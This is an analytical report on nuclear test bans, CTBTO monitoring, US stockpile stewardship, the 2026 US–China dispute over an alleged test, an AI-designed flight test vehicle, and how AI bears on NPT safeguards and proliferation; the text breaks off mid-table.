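Until 1963, the nuclear powers exploded most of their test bombs in the open air. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll yielded about 15 megatons, roughly two and a half times what its designers had expected. The fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists also found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in milk and children's teeth. Fallout harmed people in the countries that ran the tests and in countries that had no part in the arms race.

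### The 1963 treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a complete test ban in 1958, but they could not agree on inspections. Seismometers could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of unexplained tremors. The Soviet Union suspected that the inspectors would spy. In August 1962, the United States and Britain offered a partial ban instead, which the Soviet Union rejected. It would have banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from outside the testing country, and left underground tests legal.

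The Cuban missile crisis followed two months later. Afterwards, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to allow two or three inspections a year as part of a complete ban. President John F. Kennedy's negotiators wanted eight to ten, and later seven. In July 1963, Khrushchev gave up on the complete ban and accepted a partial one. The three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

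The crisis probably helped, because Khrushchev accepted much the same terms after it that he had refused before. But both superpowers had also just finished very large series of tests, and Moscow was quarrelling with China, which was close to testing its first bomb. Prager and Córdova Carrizales (2026), in *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?*, attribute the treaty to public concern about fallout and the arms race.

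Each side made a real concession by giving up tests in the atmosphere, and the treaty counts as a verified limit because each could check the other with its own aircraft, sensors and satellites. But the concession did little to slow weapons design. The danger from fallout depended on where the bombs exploded, so governments could remove most of it by moving the tests underground. Kennedy won the support of his military chiefs partly by promising a vigorous underground programme and well-funded laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) counts 928 tests in Nevada between 1951 and 1992, 828 of them underground. A further treaty in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

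### A ban on every explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 removed the exception for underground tests but does not define a nuclear explosion. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the five recognised nuclear powers all understand the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Under this zero-yield rule, scientists may still compress plutonium with ordinary explosives in subcritical experiments, where the chain reaction dies out. A Hoover Institution analysis expresses less confidence that everyone shares this understanding, because Russia and China say they observe a moratorium on testing without specifying what counts as a test.

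The CTBTO monitors the ban with four kinds of sensor.

| Sensor | What it detects | Planned stations |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Shock waves in the ground, especially from underground explosions | 170 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves travelling through the oceans | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-frequency sound in the air, from explosions in the atmosphere or near the surface | 60 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, xenon gas | 80 |

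The monitoring network is planned to have 337 facilities, including 16 laboratories that analyse radioactive samples, and 307 were operating in February 2026. Only the radionuclide sensors can prove that an explosion was nuclear, and a well-sealed underground test may release too little radioactive material for them to detect. According to Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, the network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the yield at Hiroshima. It detected all six North Korean tests. But a test just above the zero-yield limit might release the energy of only two kilograms of TNT, so the ban forbids explosions far smaller than the network can identify.

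The treaty provides for short-notice on-site inspections to address this gap, but they cannot begin until it enters into force. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. The Korea Times reports that the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023. India's objection dates from the negotiations, when its ambassador said India would not accept limits while other countries refused to commit to eliminating their weapons.

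### Sorting the signals

Earthquakes and mining blasts account for most of what the seismic stations record. Software groups the signals into possible events and publishes an automatic list, which human analysts correct. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026) reports that analysts rejected more than 58% of the automatic events in its dataset. One reason is that the standard software uses data only from stations that recorded something. Analysts also check which stations should have recorded the event but did not, and the paper describes a classifier trained to do the same.

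The CTBTO's own machine-learning system, NET-VISA, also uses those silences. It starts with a statistical model of where seismic events occur and how likely each station is to detect them, then searches for the set of events that best explains the record. In early trials, it missed about 60% fewer events than the standard software. According to Le Bras of the CTBTO, NET-VISA has run alongside that software since January 2018. Analysts review the standard list first, then see only the additional events NET-VISA found. In 2023, the organisation was still preparing it for full operational use (Miljanovic Tamarit, *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*).

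SIGVISA, a research prototype, works directly from the recorded waveforms, so it can combine signals too faint to register as detections at any one station. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) compared its results and those of the other methods with a reference list of events.

| Method | Share of reported events that were real | Share of reference events found |
|---|---|---|
| Standard automatic software | 51% | 6.4% |
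| NET-VISA | 54.7% | 7.3% |
| SIGVISA, matched to the standard software | 51% | 19.3% |
| SIGVISA, most sensitive setting | 14% | 33% |
| Human analysts | Nearly 100% | 9% |

NET-VISA's advantage looks much smaller here than in the early trials, probably because the reference list included many events that analysts also miss. SIGVISA found three times as many events as the standard software without a higher rate of false events. At its most sensitive setting, though, it produced about six false events for every real one, which is a serious drawback when a false alarm may lead to an accusation against a government. Detecting a faint event also does not establish whether it was nuclear.

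### Stockpile stewardship

The last American nuclear test, called Divider, took place on 23 September 1992 (Grant 2021, *Bridging Divider*). Two years later, the government began the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which maintains and certifies nuclear weapons by computation and non-nuclear experiments instead of explosive tests. Scientists carry out subcritical experiments, study fusion with lasers, and use supercomputers to model exploding warheads. They check the models against measurements from the old tests.

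The programme mattered politically because the directors of the three weapons laboratories must assess the arsenal every year. If they had said they could not do this without tests, a ban would have had little chance in Washington. When President Bill Clinton committed the United States to a zero-yield treaty in August 1995, he made stewardship a condition of American participation. He also said he would be prepared to withdraw if officials could no longer certify a critical weapon. As in 1963, the government gained support for a test ban by promising the laboratories more research. The Senate still rejected the treaty in 1999, for reasons that included party politics and doubts about stewardship and verification.

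A test ban also lets engineers test much of a weapon as often as they like. In 2002, the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, pointed out that a modern warhead has about 6,000 components and that the ban restricts tests of only the nuclear parts. The Academies assumed that the arsenal would not need new nuclear designs that required explosive tests.

Critics thought the laboratories would use the same tools to design new weapons. JASON, a group of independent scientists that supported the programme's science, warned in 1994 that other countries might see it as a way for the United States to keep developing more sophisticated bombs. Prager and Córdova Carrizales argue that this is what happened. The programme's 1994 strategy stated that nobody was designing new weapons, but by 2018 official policy rejected a rigid rule against new nuclear capabilities. In their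 view, stewardship violates the spirit of the test ban, whose preamble lists limiting the "development and qualitative improvement" of nuclear weapons among its aims. They would prefer a world with neither tests nor a large stewardship programme, and accept that this would mean slightly less certainty about whether the weapons work.

They are right that design has continued, but they go too far in treating the programme as equivalent to testing. A 2012 report by the US National Research Council, which the Hoover analysis draws on, found that the United States, Russia and China probably could not deploy strategic weapons outside their test experience without several multi-kiloton explosions. Computation has let designers modify the kinds of weapon they have already exploded, but it has not shown that they can safely go beyond those kinds. The proposals to stop the hydrogen bomb before its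 first test depended on a similar limit, which was much tighter in 1949 and 1952 because designers had so little test experience.

### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

On 30 October 2025, President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered the military to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He did not say whether he meant explosions. Three days later, his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the tests under discussion were not nuclear explosions. Vladimir Putin nevertheless told the Russian military on 5 November to begin preparing for tests, according to Lendon's *Good news* (2026). A Russian deputy foreign minister said that Russia would test only if the United States did so first (AP, *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*, 2026).

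On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that produced a nuclear yield. He accused China of carrying out one on 22 June 2020 and of preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, describes this as the first direct American charge that China had violated its test-ban obligations. DiNanno also said that China had hidden its tests by decoupling, which means exploding a device in a large cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock.

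The seismic evidence is thin. A station in Kazakhstan recorded a tremor of magnitude 2.75. An ordinary underground explosion of that magnitude would have a yield of about 10 tonnes by the American estimate, or 20 tonnes by the method of the 2012 report. That report found that a cavity in hard rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. If China used one, the true yield could have been anywhere from 200 to 800 tonnes. That would be consistent with the American claim of large, muffled tests, but the tremor does not show that there was a cavity.

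Floyd (2026) said on 17 February that the CTBTO had found two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and could not determine their cause with confidence. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, judged that the signal was consistent with an explosion but that an earthquake could produce a similar one. Rodgers and Bermudez conclude in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that images of the test site do not settle the matter either. American officials may have other, unpublished intelligence.

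China called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. Its ambassador in Vienna argued that the CTBTO had detected no event with the characteristics of a nuclear explosion, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). That does not clear China, because both events were far below the size at which the CTBTO's network can identify a nuclear test. Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, repeated the accusation in March and put the yield of the Chinese tests at "hundreds of tons", according to Axios' *China's nuke tests "are not small," NNSA boss says* (2026).

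The United States has since worked on ways to check. On 30 September, NNSA (2026) announced that it had set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to recognise a decoupled test. American diplomats were also holding confidential talks with China, in which they proposed radiation and seismic sensors, according to Kommersant's *WSJ*, a Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal report. A 2023 American offer would have let each country bring radiation detectors to the others' subcritical experiments. Such visits could show that an experiment stayed within the zero-yield rule, but would not rule out a secret test elsewhere.

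By 10 September 2026, the Trump administration had taken no active steps that year towards an explosive test, although the Arms Control Association believed the White House was still exploring the option. A month later, nobody had independently confirmed the American accusations. The last declared nuclear test was North Korea's, in September 2017. In November, Floyd warned that another test by any country could set off a "domino effect", according to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency.

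### Whether AI makes tests less useful or more

Better models could reduce the need for tests. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023), a strategy for the NNSA, reports that surrogate models, which learn to imitate a slow simulation, have run up to 1,000 times faster with only a limited loss of accuracy. At that rate, a ten-hour calculation would take 36 seconds. But a surrogate may need tens of thousands of training examples or more. If a laboratory had to run 20,000 ten-hour simulations to train one, it would save computing time overall only after designers had used the model a little over 20,000 times. Surrogates are therefore better suited to searching through many possible designs than to a single check.

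Kulacki (2025) writes in *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests* that the United States and China may both already be able to develop reliable new warheads without test explosions. An opinion piece in Firstpost argues that AI will extend this ability by shortening design cycles and reducing uncertainty.

The evidence that surrogates speed up calculations is much stronger than the evidence that they reduce uncertainty. A surrogate trained on simulations also learns their errors. The 1954 Bikini test was much larger than expected because its designers had overlooked how much one form of lithium would add to the explosion. A surrogate trained on their calculations would have made the same wrong prediction more quickly. Revealing the mistake would have required better physics or a real measurement.

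AI might make test data more valuable. Ahrens and colleagues list the small number of full-scale experiments and underground tests among the main obstacles to machine learning in weapons work. *Revealing Hidden Data at Scale Using AI* (Ham, 2026) describes an AI tool that Los Alamos has built to search its old weapons data, and Scientific American reports that the government plans to extract more data from records on paper and film. Countries with small archives cannot catch up this way.

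The United States has conducted 1,030 tests, or 1,054 including those it held jointly with Britain. Russia has conducted 715 and China 45. A simple statistical rule shows why another test would be worth more to China. If every test measured the same quantity independently, the uncertainty would shrink with the square root of the number of tests:

uncertainty ∝ 1/√n.

One more test would then reduce China's uncertainty by about 1.1% and America's by about 0.05%. To halve its uncertainty, China would need 135 more tests and the United States 3,090. These figures illustrate diminishing returns but do not predict what either country would learn, because real tests vary in design and purpose, and one with modern instruments could yield more information than several older ones.

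Specialists reach the same conclusion without the formula. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that a return to full-scale testing would let Russia, and particularly China, close the gap with the United States. In 2002, Kulacki heard a Chinese weapons scientist complain that the superpowers had wanted the test ban to lock in their lead. This resentment long predates today's AI, and no government has cited training AI models as a reason to test. American officials have argued for equality with Russia and China, and none has claimed a technical need. The evidence therefore supports the view that test data are scarce and useful to AI, but not yet the claim that AI is pushing any state towards a test.

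The size of a test matters too. The table combines the 2012 report's findings, as Hoover and Liang summarise them, with the CTBTO's stated threshold for an ordinary underground explosion.

| Yield | What designers could gain | Can the CTBTO identify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 2 kilograms | Safety data, answers to some questions about design codes | No |
| 1 to 100 tonnes | Partial validation of design codes, low-yield weapons | Not with confidence |
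| 100 tonnes to 1 kiloton | Improved implosion designs, proof tests of compact weapons | From about 500 tonnes |
| Several tests of many kilotons | New strategic weapons outside past test experience | Yes |

Explosions of 1 to 100 tonnes could give a government some of the data it wants for correcting its computer models. At known test sites, the network may detect underground blasts of a few tonnes or less by comparing them with earlier ones, but its data may not show what caused them, as the dispute over June 2020 shows.

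## An AI-designed test vehicle at the US nuclear weapons laboratories

Under a test ban, engineers can still fit a copy of a weapon with sensors, leave out the fissile material, and launch it from a missile or aircraft to see how its parts withstand the flight. On 24 June 2026, the NNSA announced that its laboratories had used AI to design a cheaper vehicle for collecting such data. The vehicle, Aires Tide, is a metal cone 11 feet tall that measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would undergo on the way to its target. It is not a weapon, and according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, the laboratories built it to demonstrate a concept, not for production.

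### From specification to flight

Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, outlines the design process in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026). Engineers gave the AI specifications for the vehicle and its payloads, and it produced thousands of initial options. Simulations on El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, narrowed these down. The engineers and the AI then refined the design over repeated rounds. People made the final choice and checked it against the original requirements.

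Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, explained in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that the team connected the AI to the simulation software engineers already used. An engineer could ask for a structure that held the payload in place without heating up in the atmosphere. The AI would run the simulations, compare the results and offer several options. Williams writes that the vehicle's "principal designer was another machine". In Turner's more modest account, the engineers still set the problem and the AI mainly saved them the labour of preparing each simulation.

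A 3D printer in Albuquerque then made the body by melting a powdered nickel alloy with lasers, one thin layer at a time. In less than six days, it printed seven pieces at once, nested inside each other in a block 18 inches high. Workers then separated the pieces and assembled them into the full cone.

In May, at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, the laboratories dropped two smaller versions of Aires Tide from a balloon at 32,000 feet. NNSA called both drops successful, and SIGNAL Media reports that the team recovered one of the two vehicles. The drops tested whether the vehicle fell stably and whether its sensors worked, but they did not come close to reproducing the conditions of a real re-entry. Even without air resistance, an object falling from that height would reach only about 440 metres per second, while a warhead from an intercontinental missile re-enters the atmosphere at roughly 7,000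 metres per second.

### What the speed and cost figures compare

NNSA says it developed Aires Tide seven times faster and 15 times more cheaply than with "traditional manufacturing". It did not give the cost or schedule of the conventional vehicle it had in mind, and other official figures differ.

| Who gave the figure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA | Developing Aires Tide and "traditional manufacturing" | 7 times faster, 15 times cheaper |
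| Sandia | Five months to design, build and test several vehicles, against about two years normally | About 5 times faster |
| Williams | Cost per flight test, against current vehicles at $1–2 million each | Perhaps 10 times cheaper |

These figures may all be right, because they measure different things, but none isolates the effect of AI. Printing seven pieces together would have saved time and money even if people had designed every part without AI. The laboratories would have needed to print a conventionally designed vehicle as well to separate the effect of AI from that of printing.

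The five-month figure covers October 2025 to March 2026, so it also excludes some of the preparation. According to Williams's essay in War on the Rocks, an industry team had already spent most of a year getting its AI model to run on a secure computer at Los Alamos. The figure therefore understates the effort that went into this first vehicle, but it is a reasonable guide to the speed of future projects, because the next one would not have to repeat all of that work.

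### Commercial AI on classified computers

Aires Tide was the first demonstration of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the programme, which connects the national laboratories' supercomputers with AI models and government data. Much of it concerns civilian science. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion, partly in computing time and access to models. Williams lists the aims for nuclear weapons as better warhead designs, new materials and faster production.

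The AI model came from OpenAI. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that the company's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer that the three weapons laboratories share. Venado had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Williams says the laboratories' version has safety restrictions adapted to national security work and runs on computers with no connection to outside networks.

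This partnership's stated purpose has grown. When Los Alamos and OpenAI announced it in early 2025, they said it would focus on "reducing the risk of nuclear war" and securing nuclear materials, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Getting Into the Nuclear Weapons Game*. In August, the laboratory cited research on ageing plutonium and protection against biological threats as examples. Two months later, the laboratories began designing Aires Tide, which Williams presents as a model for developing complex weapons quickly.

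Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says it has had a machine-learning project for weapons design, called Vidya, since 2019. Livermore scientists have also worked with the other two laboratories on AI agents that help design fusion experiments, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Aires Tide added a general-purpose commercial model and a complete path from specification to flight. Because that model dates from 2025, newer ones may be able to do more than the project showed.

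### Money for faster weapons

For the 2027 fiscal year, NNSA asked Congress for $499 million for Rapid and Advanced Capabilities, a programme meant to design and prototype new weapons faster. This is 64% more than the 2026 figure for the offices that the programme absorbs, which Liang (2026) gives as $305 million in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*. The money is not specifically for AI. The programme combines four existing activities, according to the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, and much of the work would be ordinary engineering.

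According to the April 2026 *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*, a new rapid-capabilities team is supposed to demonstrate a novel system within two years and deliver a usable weapon within another two. NNSA is also studying new weapon concepts with the Pentagon, including better ways to destroy deeply buried targets. A separate $100 million budget line appears to refer to three new designs. Liang thinks one is probably a bunker-busting bomb. The other two may be a warhead on a new re-entry vehicle and a future warhead for use at sea.

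Congress had not passed the 2027 budget by late November. The Department of Energy and its laboratories were working at 2026 funding levels under a temporary measure due to expire on 11 December.

### The steps that remain slow

A test vehicle leaves out the parts of a nuclear weapon that are hardest to make and approve. The table shows where AI has helped or could help, and what would still take time.

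| Step | What AI could speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and internal layout | Generating and comparing options | Agreeing on requirements with the armed forces |
| Flight testing | Designing cheap test vehicles | Access to missiles, aircraft and test ranges |
| Certification | Simulations and searches of old test data | Physical experiments to check the simulations |
| Plutonium cores | Some inspection and planning | Building plants and reaching a steady rate of production |
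| Uranium parts | Some inspection and planning | A new plant due for completion in January 2032 |

Plutonium is the clearest example. NNSA wants to be making 80 plutonium cores, or pits, a year as close to 2030 as possible. It requested $4.9 billion for this in 2027, almost ten times what it requested for rapid development. Williams told Congress that the production system "lacks both the capability and capacity" to meet demand on time, and that Los Alamos aims to make at least 100 pits in total by the end of 2028.

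The new uranium plant in Tennessee has been an official requirement since 2004. Its cost has risen from an earlier baseline of $6.5 billion to $10.35 billion. The Department of Energy blames the delays on labour shortages, late equipment and overly optimistic planning, among other things. AI might improve the planning, but designing warheads faster would not have sped up construction.

Certification is less clear-cut, because the simulations behind it need real measurements. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* describes a rocket test for another new weapon system, which measured vibration during re-entry because engineers needed to check their models of it. Aires Tide could help if a full-sized version survives a real re-entry. The laboratories now have to fit their tests around the armed forces' schedule, and a cheap vehicle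 of their own would let them fly more often. More flights would improve confidence in a weapon's structure and electronics but provide no data on the nuclear explosion itself.

A simple formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, shows how the slow steps limit the benefit. If design takes up a fraction f of the whole programme and becomes s times faster, the programme as a whole speeds up by

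1 / [(1 − f) + f/s].

Suppose a new warhead takes 12 years, three of them spent on design. Making design seven times faster would cut the total to about 9.4 years, an overall speed-up by a factor of 1.27. Even instant design would leave nine years of other work. These numbers are illustrative, and in practice the steps overlap.

A weapon that reuses nuclear parts from an existing warhead would need no new pits, so design and testing would take up a larger share of its schedule. Williams's four-year target seems to depend on projects of this kind, since the W93, a new submarine warhead, will not enter production until the mid-2030s. NNSA can also move quickly without the Genesis Mission. It finished the first B61-13, a new version of an old bomb, in May 2025, almost a year early and six months before the mission began.

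### Whether speed discourages rivals

Williams denies that the United States is in an arms race with Russia or China. He calls the contest a "capabilities race", centred on science and manufacturing, and argues that America's speed will discourage its rivals from introducing new kinds of nuclear weapon. On this reasoning, a new weapon gives a country an advantage only until others respond, so if the United States can respond quickly, the advantage will be brief and may not be worth the cost. This speed can deter rivals only if they know about it, which may be one reason NNSA displayed Aires Tide at a fair on the National Mall.

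This is a serious argument, and the two-state game earlier in this report shows how it could work. American speed would reduce G, the rival's gain from racing alone. If the shared hazard is 8 and G falls from 4 to 2, the rival would need to be only 40% sure of American restraint to hold back, instead of 50%. If the hazard is 3, the same cut means the rival would hold back if it were more than 80% sure, whereas before it would have raced whatever it expected the United States to do.

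But American speed would also increase L, the rival's loss if it holds back and the United States does not. If L rises from 6 to 10 and G falls to 2, the rival needs to be 57% sure if the hazard is 8 and 89% sure if it is 3.

| | Confidence the rival needs, H = 8 | Confidence the rival needs, H = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original values (G = 4, L = 6) | 50% | Races regardless |
| Smaller gain from racing alone (G = 2, L = 6) | 40% | 80% |
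| Smaller gain and larger loss (G = 2, L = 10) | 57% | 89% |

Williams's argument leaves out a loss larger than the gain it describes. It also assumes that a rival will see American speed as a way of responding to others. Jervis argued that the security dilemma, in which measures one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe, is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The United States could use the same computers and printers to respond to a new Russian weapon or to produce a new weapon first, and nothing about the equipment would show which the government intended.

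Williams's stated intentions would not reassure a rival. He wants weapons beyond those already planned, and NNSA is looking for better ways to destroy deeply buried targets, which could include command bunkers. His argument would be more convincing if the United States kept the new capability in reserve, with designs and factories ready, and built a new weapon only if a rival did so first. The United States would then have less reason to fear being left behind and could show more restraint.

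Earlier cases offer little evidence that an American lead discourages imitation. The Soviet Union put multiple warheads on its missiles after the United States did, and it first responded to SDI by expanding its own projects. It later turned to cheap countermeasures, which suggests that a rival may decide not to copy an expensive system, but those countermeasures included new weapons.

Some military critics have a related worry. In *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority-Brinkmanship Theory*, McGinnis-Welsh, an Air Force major, warns that the American habit of developing technology without a coherent strategy could restart an unsustainable arms race. McGinnis-Welsh supports a modern nuclear force and opposes the pursuit of superiority, not AI. The warning still applies to rapid development, because a shorter schedule leaves less time to decide what a new weapon is for.

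The spending figures fit either label. The administration's total request for nuclear weapons rose from $87 billion in 2026 to $98 billion in 2027, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book Fact Sheet* (2026). Much of this money is for replacing old missiles, submarines and bombers, which the United States would probably have done anyway. But Williams justified the urgency to Congress by pointing to China's growing arsenal and Russia's new weapons. When governments build faster because their rivals are building, they are acting much like governments in an arms race, even if they compete more over quality than numbers.

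Williams argues in War on the Rocks that AI and 3D printing get around two old obstacles to advanced weapons, scarce engineering talent and high production costs. He gives the example of the Tallboy, a British bomb of the Second World War that depended on the genius of one engineer, Barnes Wallis. If these tools get around the obstacles for the United States, they may eventually do the same for countries with fewer skilled designers, a possible shared hazard that Williams does not count as a drawback. He replies that an ordinary user cannot get a useful weapon design out of a commercial AI model. This reply is strong for nuclear warheads, because the American laboratories have classified data and test records that others lack. It is weaker for missile bodies and other non-nuclear parts, where much more of the knowledge is public.

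### China, Russia and proposals for limits

Much less is public about similar work in China and Russia. Williams told Fox News (*Trump admin unveils 11-foot-tall, AI-designed nuclear test flight vehicle*, 2026) that there was "no question" that the United States was in an AI capabilities race with China, but he was speaking about AI in general and gave no example of a Chinese warhead or test vehicle designed with it. The threats he listed for Congress were China's growing arsenal and alleged nuclear tests, and Russia's exotic weapons and nuclear threats over Ukraine, none of which is evidence of AI-assisted design. Both countries have strong weapons laboratories and good reason to use the same methods, so they are probably trying to. But the claim that the United States is racing against a comparable programme rests on that expectation rather than on published evidence.

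Aires Tide does not seem to have provoked the kind of protest that Golden Dome did. The Russian news site Lenta.ru summarised the Fox News report a day later, including Williams's comparison with the Manhattan Project, but quoted no Russian official. One reason may be that a small cone dropped from a balloon is a much less obvious threat than interceptors in orbit. Moscow and Beijing may also not want to draw attention to their own research.

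No nuclear-armed government appears to have proposed limits on using AI to design nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans development but does not bind any of them, and the pledge by Biden and Xi covers only decisions to use the weapons. Williams makes the same distinction between use and design, reserving decisions on use for the president while encouraging AI in design.

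The debate in Washington is mostly about money. FedScoop reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* notes that some members have raised warhead development and rising costs at hearings. Other proposals would expand the work. According to the website Legis1, one pending bill would authorise two new nuclear weapons for regional use, and another would require 180 pits a year by 2050.

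A government that wanted limits would find little in this project to inspect. The design work was done on classified computers, and the printer was the same model SpaceX uses to make rocket engines. The balloon drops happened in the open, but the agreements on advance notice of missile launches do not cover them. A satellite image of a falling cone also would not show that AI had designed it.

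## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: nuclear inspectors and the 2026 review conference

American weapons designers can keep their files secret without breaking a treaty. Most other governments have promised not to build nuclear weapons, but the inspectors who check that promise track plutonium and uranium, not weapon designs.

The promise comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and has 191 parties. In return, the five recognised nuclear powers agreed to pursue disarmament in good faith, and all members kept the right to civilian nuclear energy. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes this bargain as under severe strain. Rauf's *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026) reports that, at the close of that year's review conference, the United States called the agreement "the nuclear non-proliferation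 treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty".

The two halves of the bargain also differ in how outsiders can check them. States without nuclear weapons must open all their nuclear material to IAEA inspection, while the five nuclear powers have volunteered only some civilian sites. Safeguards are therefore a barrier to new nuclear powers, but they place no limit on AI-assisted design at Los Alamos or its Russian and Chinese counterparts.

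### How inspectors account for nuclear material

A government under full safeguards declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it, and reports every change. Inspectors then visit to count and weigh items, take samples for analysis, and check the seals and cameras they left behind. For each part of a plant, they work out

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

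If a plant starts with 100 kilograms, receives 40, ships 30 and ends with 109, one kilogram is unaccounted for. The discrepancy may be a measurement error, or someone may have taken the material.

The IAEA judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that could be enough for a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect the loss of that much unirradiated, weapon-usable material within about a month. For low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, the threshold is 75 kilograms of uranium-235 and the target is a year.

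Accounting works less well at very large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its records could be off by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, without anyone cheating. Seals and cameras are therefore as important as accounting.

Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, which can measure the enrichment of single microscopic particles. A plant that has declared only low-enriched uranium should not contain highly enriched dust. These environmental samples can expose undeclared work that left no trace in the accounts, but only where inspectors have access. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access beyond declared sites. Each government decides whether to accept it.

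### What a good design does not provide

A country starting from nothing can design a weapon while it builds an enrichment plant. The total time depends on whichever takes longer:

total time = the longer of design time and material time, plus assembly time.

The table uses invented durations and assumes that AI shortens design from two years to about ten weeks.

| Country | Design | Material | Assembly | Total |
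|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from nothing, no AI | 2 years | 5 years | 1 year | 6 years |
| Starts from nothing, AI-assisted design | 0.2 years | 5 years | 1 year | 6 years |
| Already has material, no AI | 2 years | 0 | 1 year | 3 years |
| Already has material, AI-assisted design | 0.2 years | 0 | 1 year | 1.2 years |

The faster design saves no time for the country starting from nothing, but it cuts the wait by more than half for one that already has the material. Iran is a difficult case because inspectors can't be sure that getting the material is still the slowest step there. Rauf reports that Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and 2026 broke the IAEA's "continuity of knowledge", its unbroken record of where the material is.

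Material is also harder to hide than work on the weapon itself, as the political scientists Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. A secret programme has to hide both. If a state has a 90% chance of hiding its weapon work and a 20% chance of hiding its enrichment, and the two are independent, its chance of hiding the whole programme is 18%. Using better software to raise the chance of hiding the weapon work to 99% would raise the overall chance only to about 20%. Doubling the chance of hiding enrichment to 40% would instead raise the overall chance to 36%.

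Based on these numbers, a safeguards inspector should worry more about an AI system that helps a state produce nuclear material undetected than about one that helps with warhead design.

### A race between concealment and detection

Allison and Herzog describe a race between two groups of technologies, and AI belongs to both. Proliferation-enabling technologies make a bomb easier to build or hide, and detection-enhancing technologies make a secret programme easier to find.

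They expect language models to help weapons programmes by replacing some of the practical know-how that has had to come from experienced people. The models could also advise on enrichment and reprocessing. Combined with 3D printing, the models might let a country make parts that export controls now stop it from buying. With fewer foreign purchases, intelligence agencies would have fewer traces to follow. A weapons programme would not need a purpose-built model, because companies already train general models in mathematics, coding and science for paying customers, and some of those skills carry over to weapons work.

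Commercial satellites now photograph the same places daily, and thermal sensors can detect heat from reactors or enrichment plants. Software can search the images for changes. It can also search trade, shipping and financial records for suspicious purchases, as national intelligence agencies already do.

Allison and Herzog express the balance as a Relative Advantage Index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t).

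P is a state's ability to hide a programme and D is the world's ability to detect one. The index is P minus D, so a positive value favours concealment. The paper starts P at 20 and D at 50, which puts the index at −30. It projects that P will follow an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then levelling off, and that D will rise in steps, because governments have usually improved detection only after a crisis. The Additional Protocol was one such step, and better tracking of trade followed the exposure of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network.

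The next table starts from their values but uses invented growth rates. Detection gains 15 points every four years. Concealment follows P(t) = 100 / (1 + 4e^(−rt)), where r is 0.5 for fast growth and 0.25 for slow.

| Year | Detection | Concealment, fast | Index, fast | Concealment, slow | Index, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 20 | −30 | 20 | −30 |
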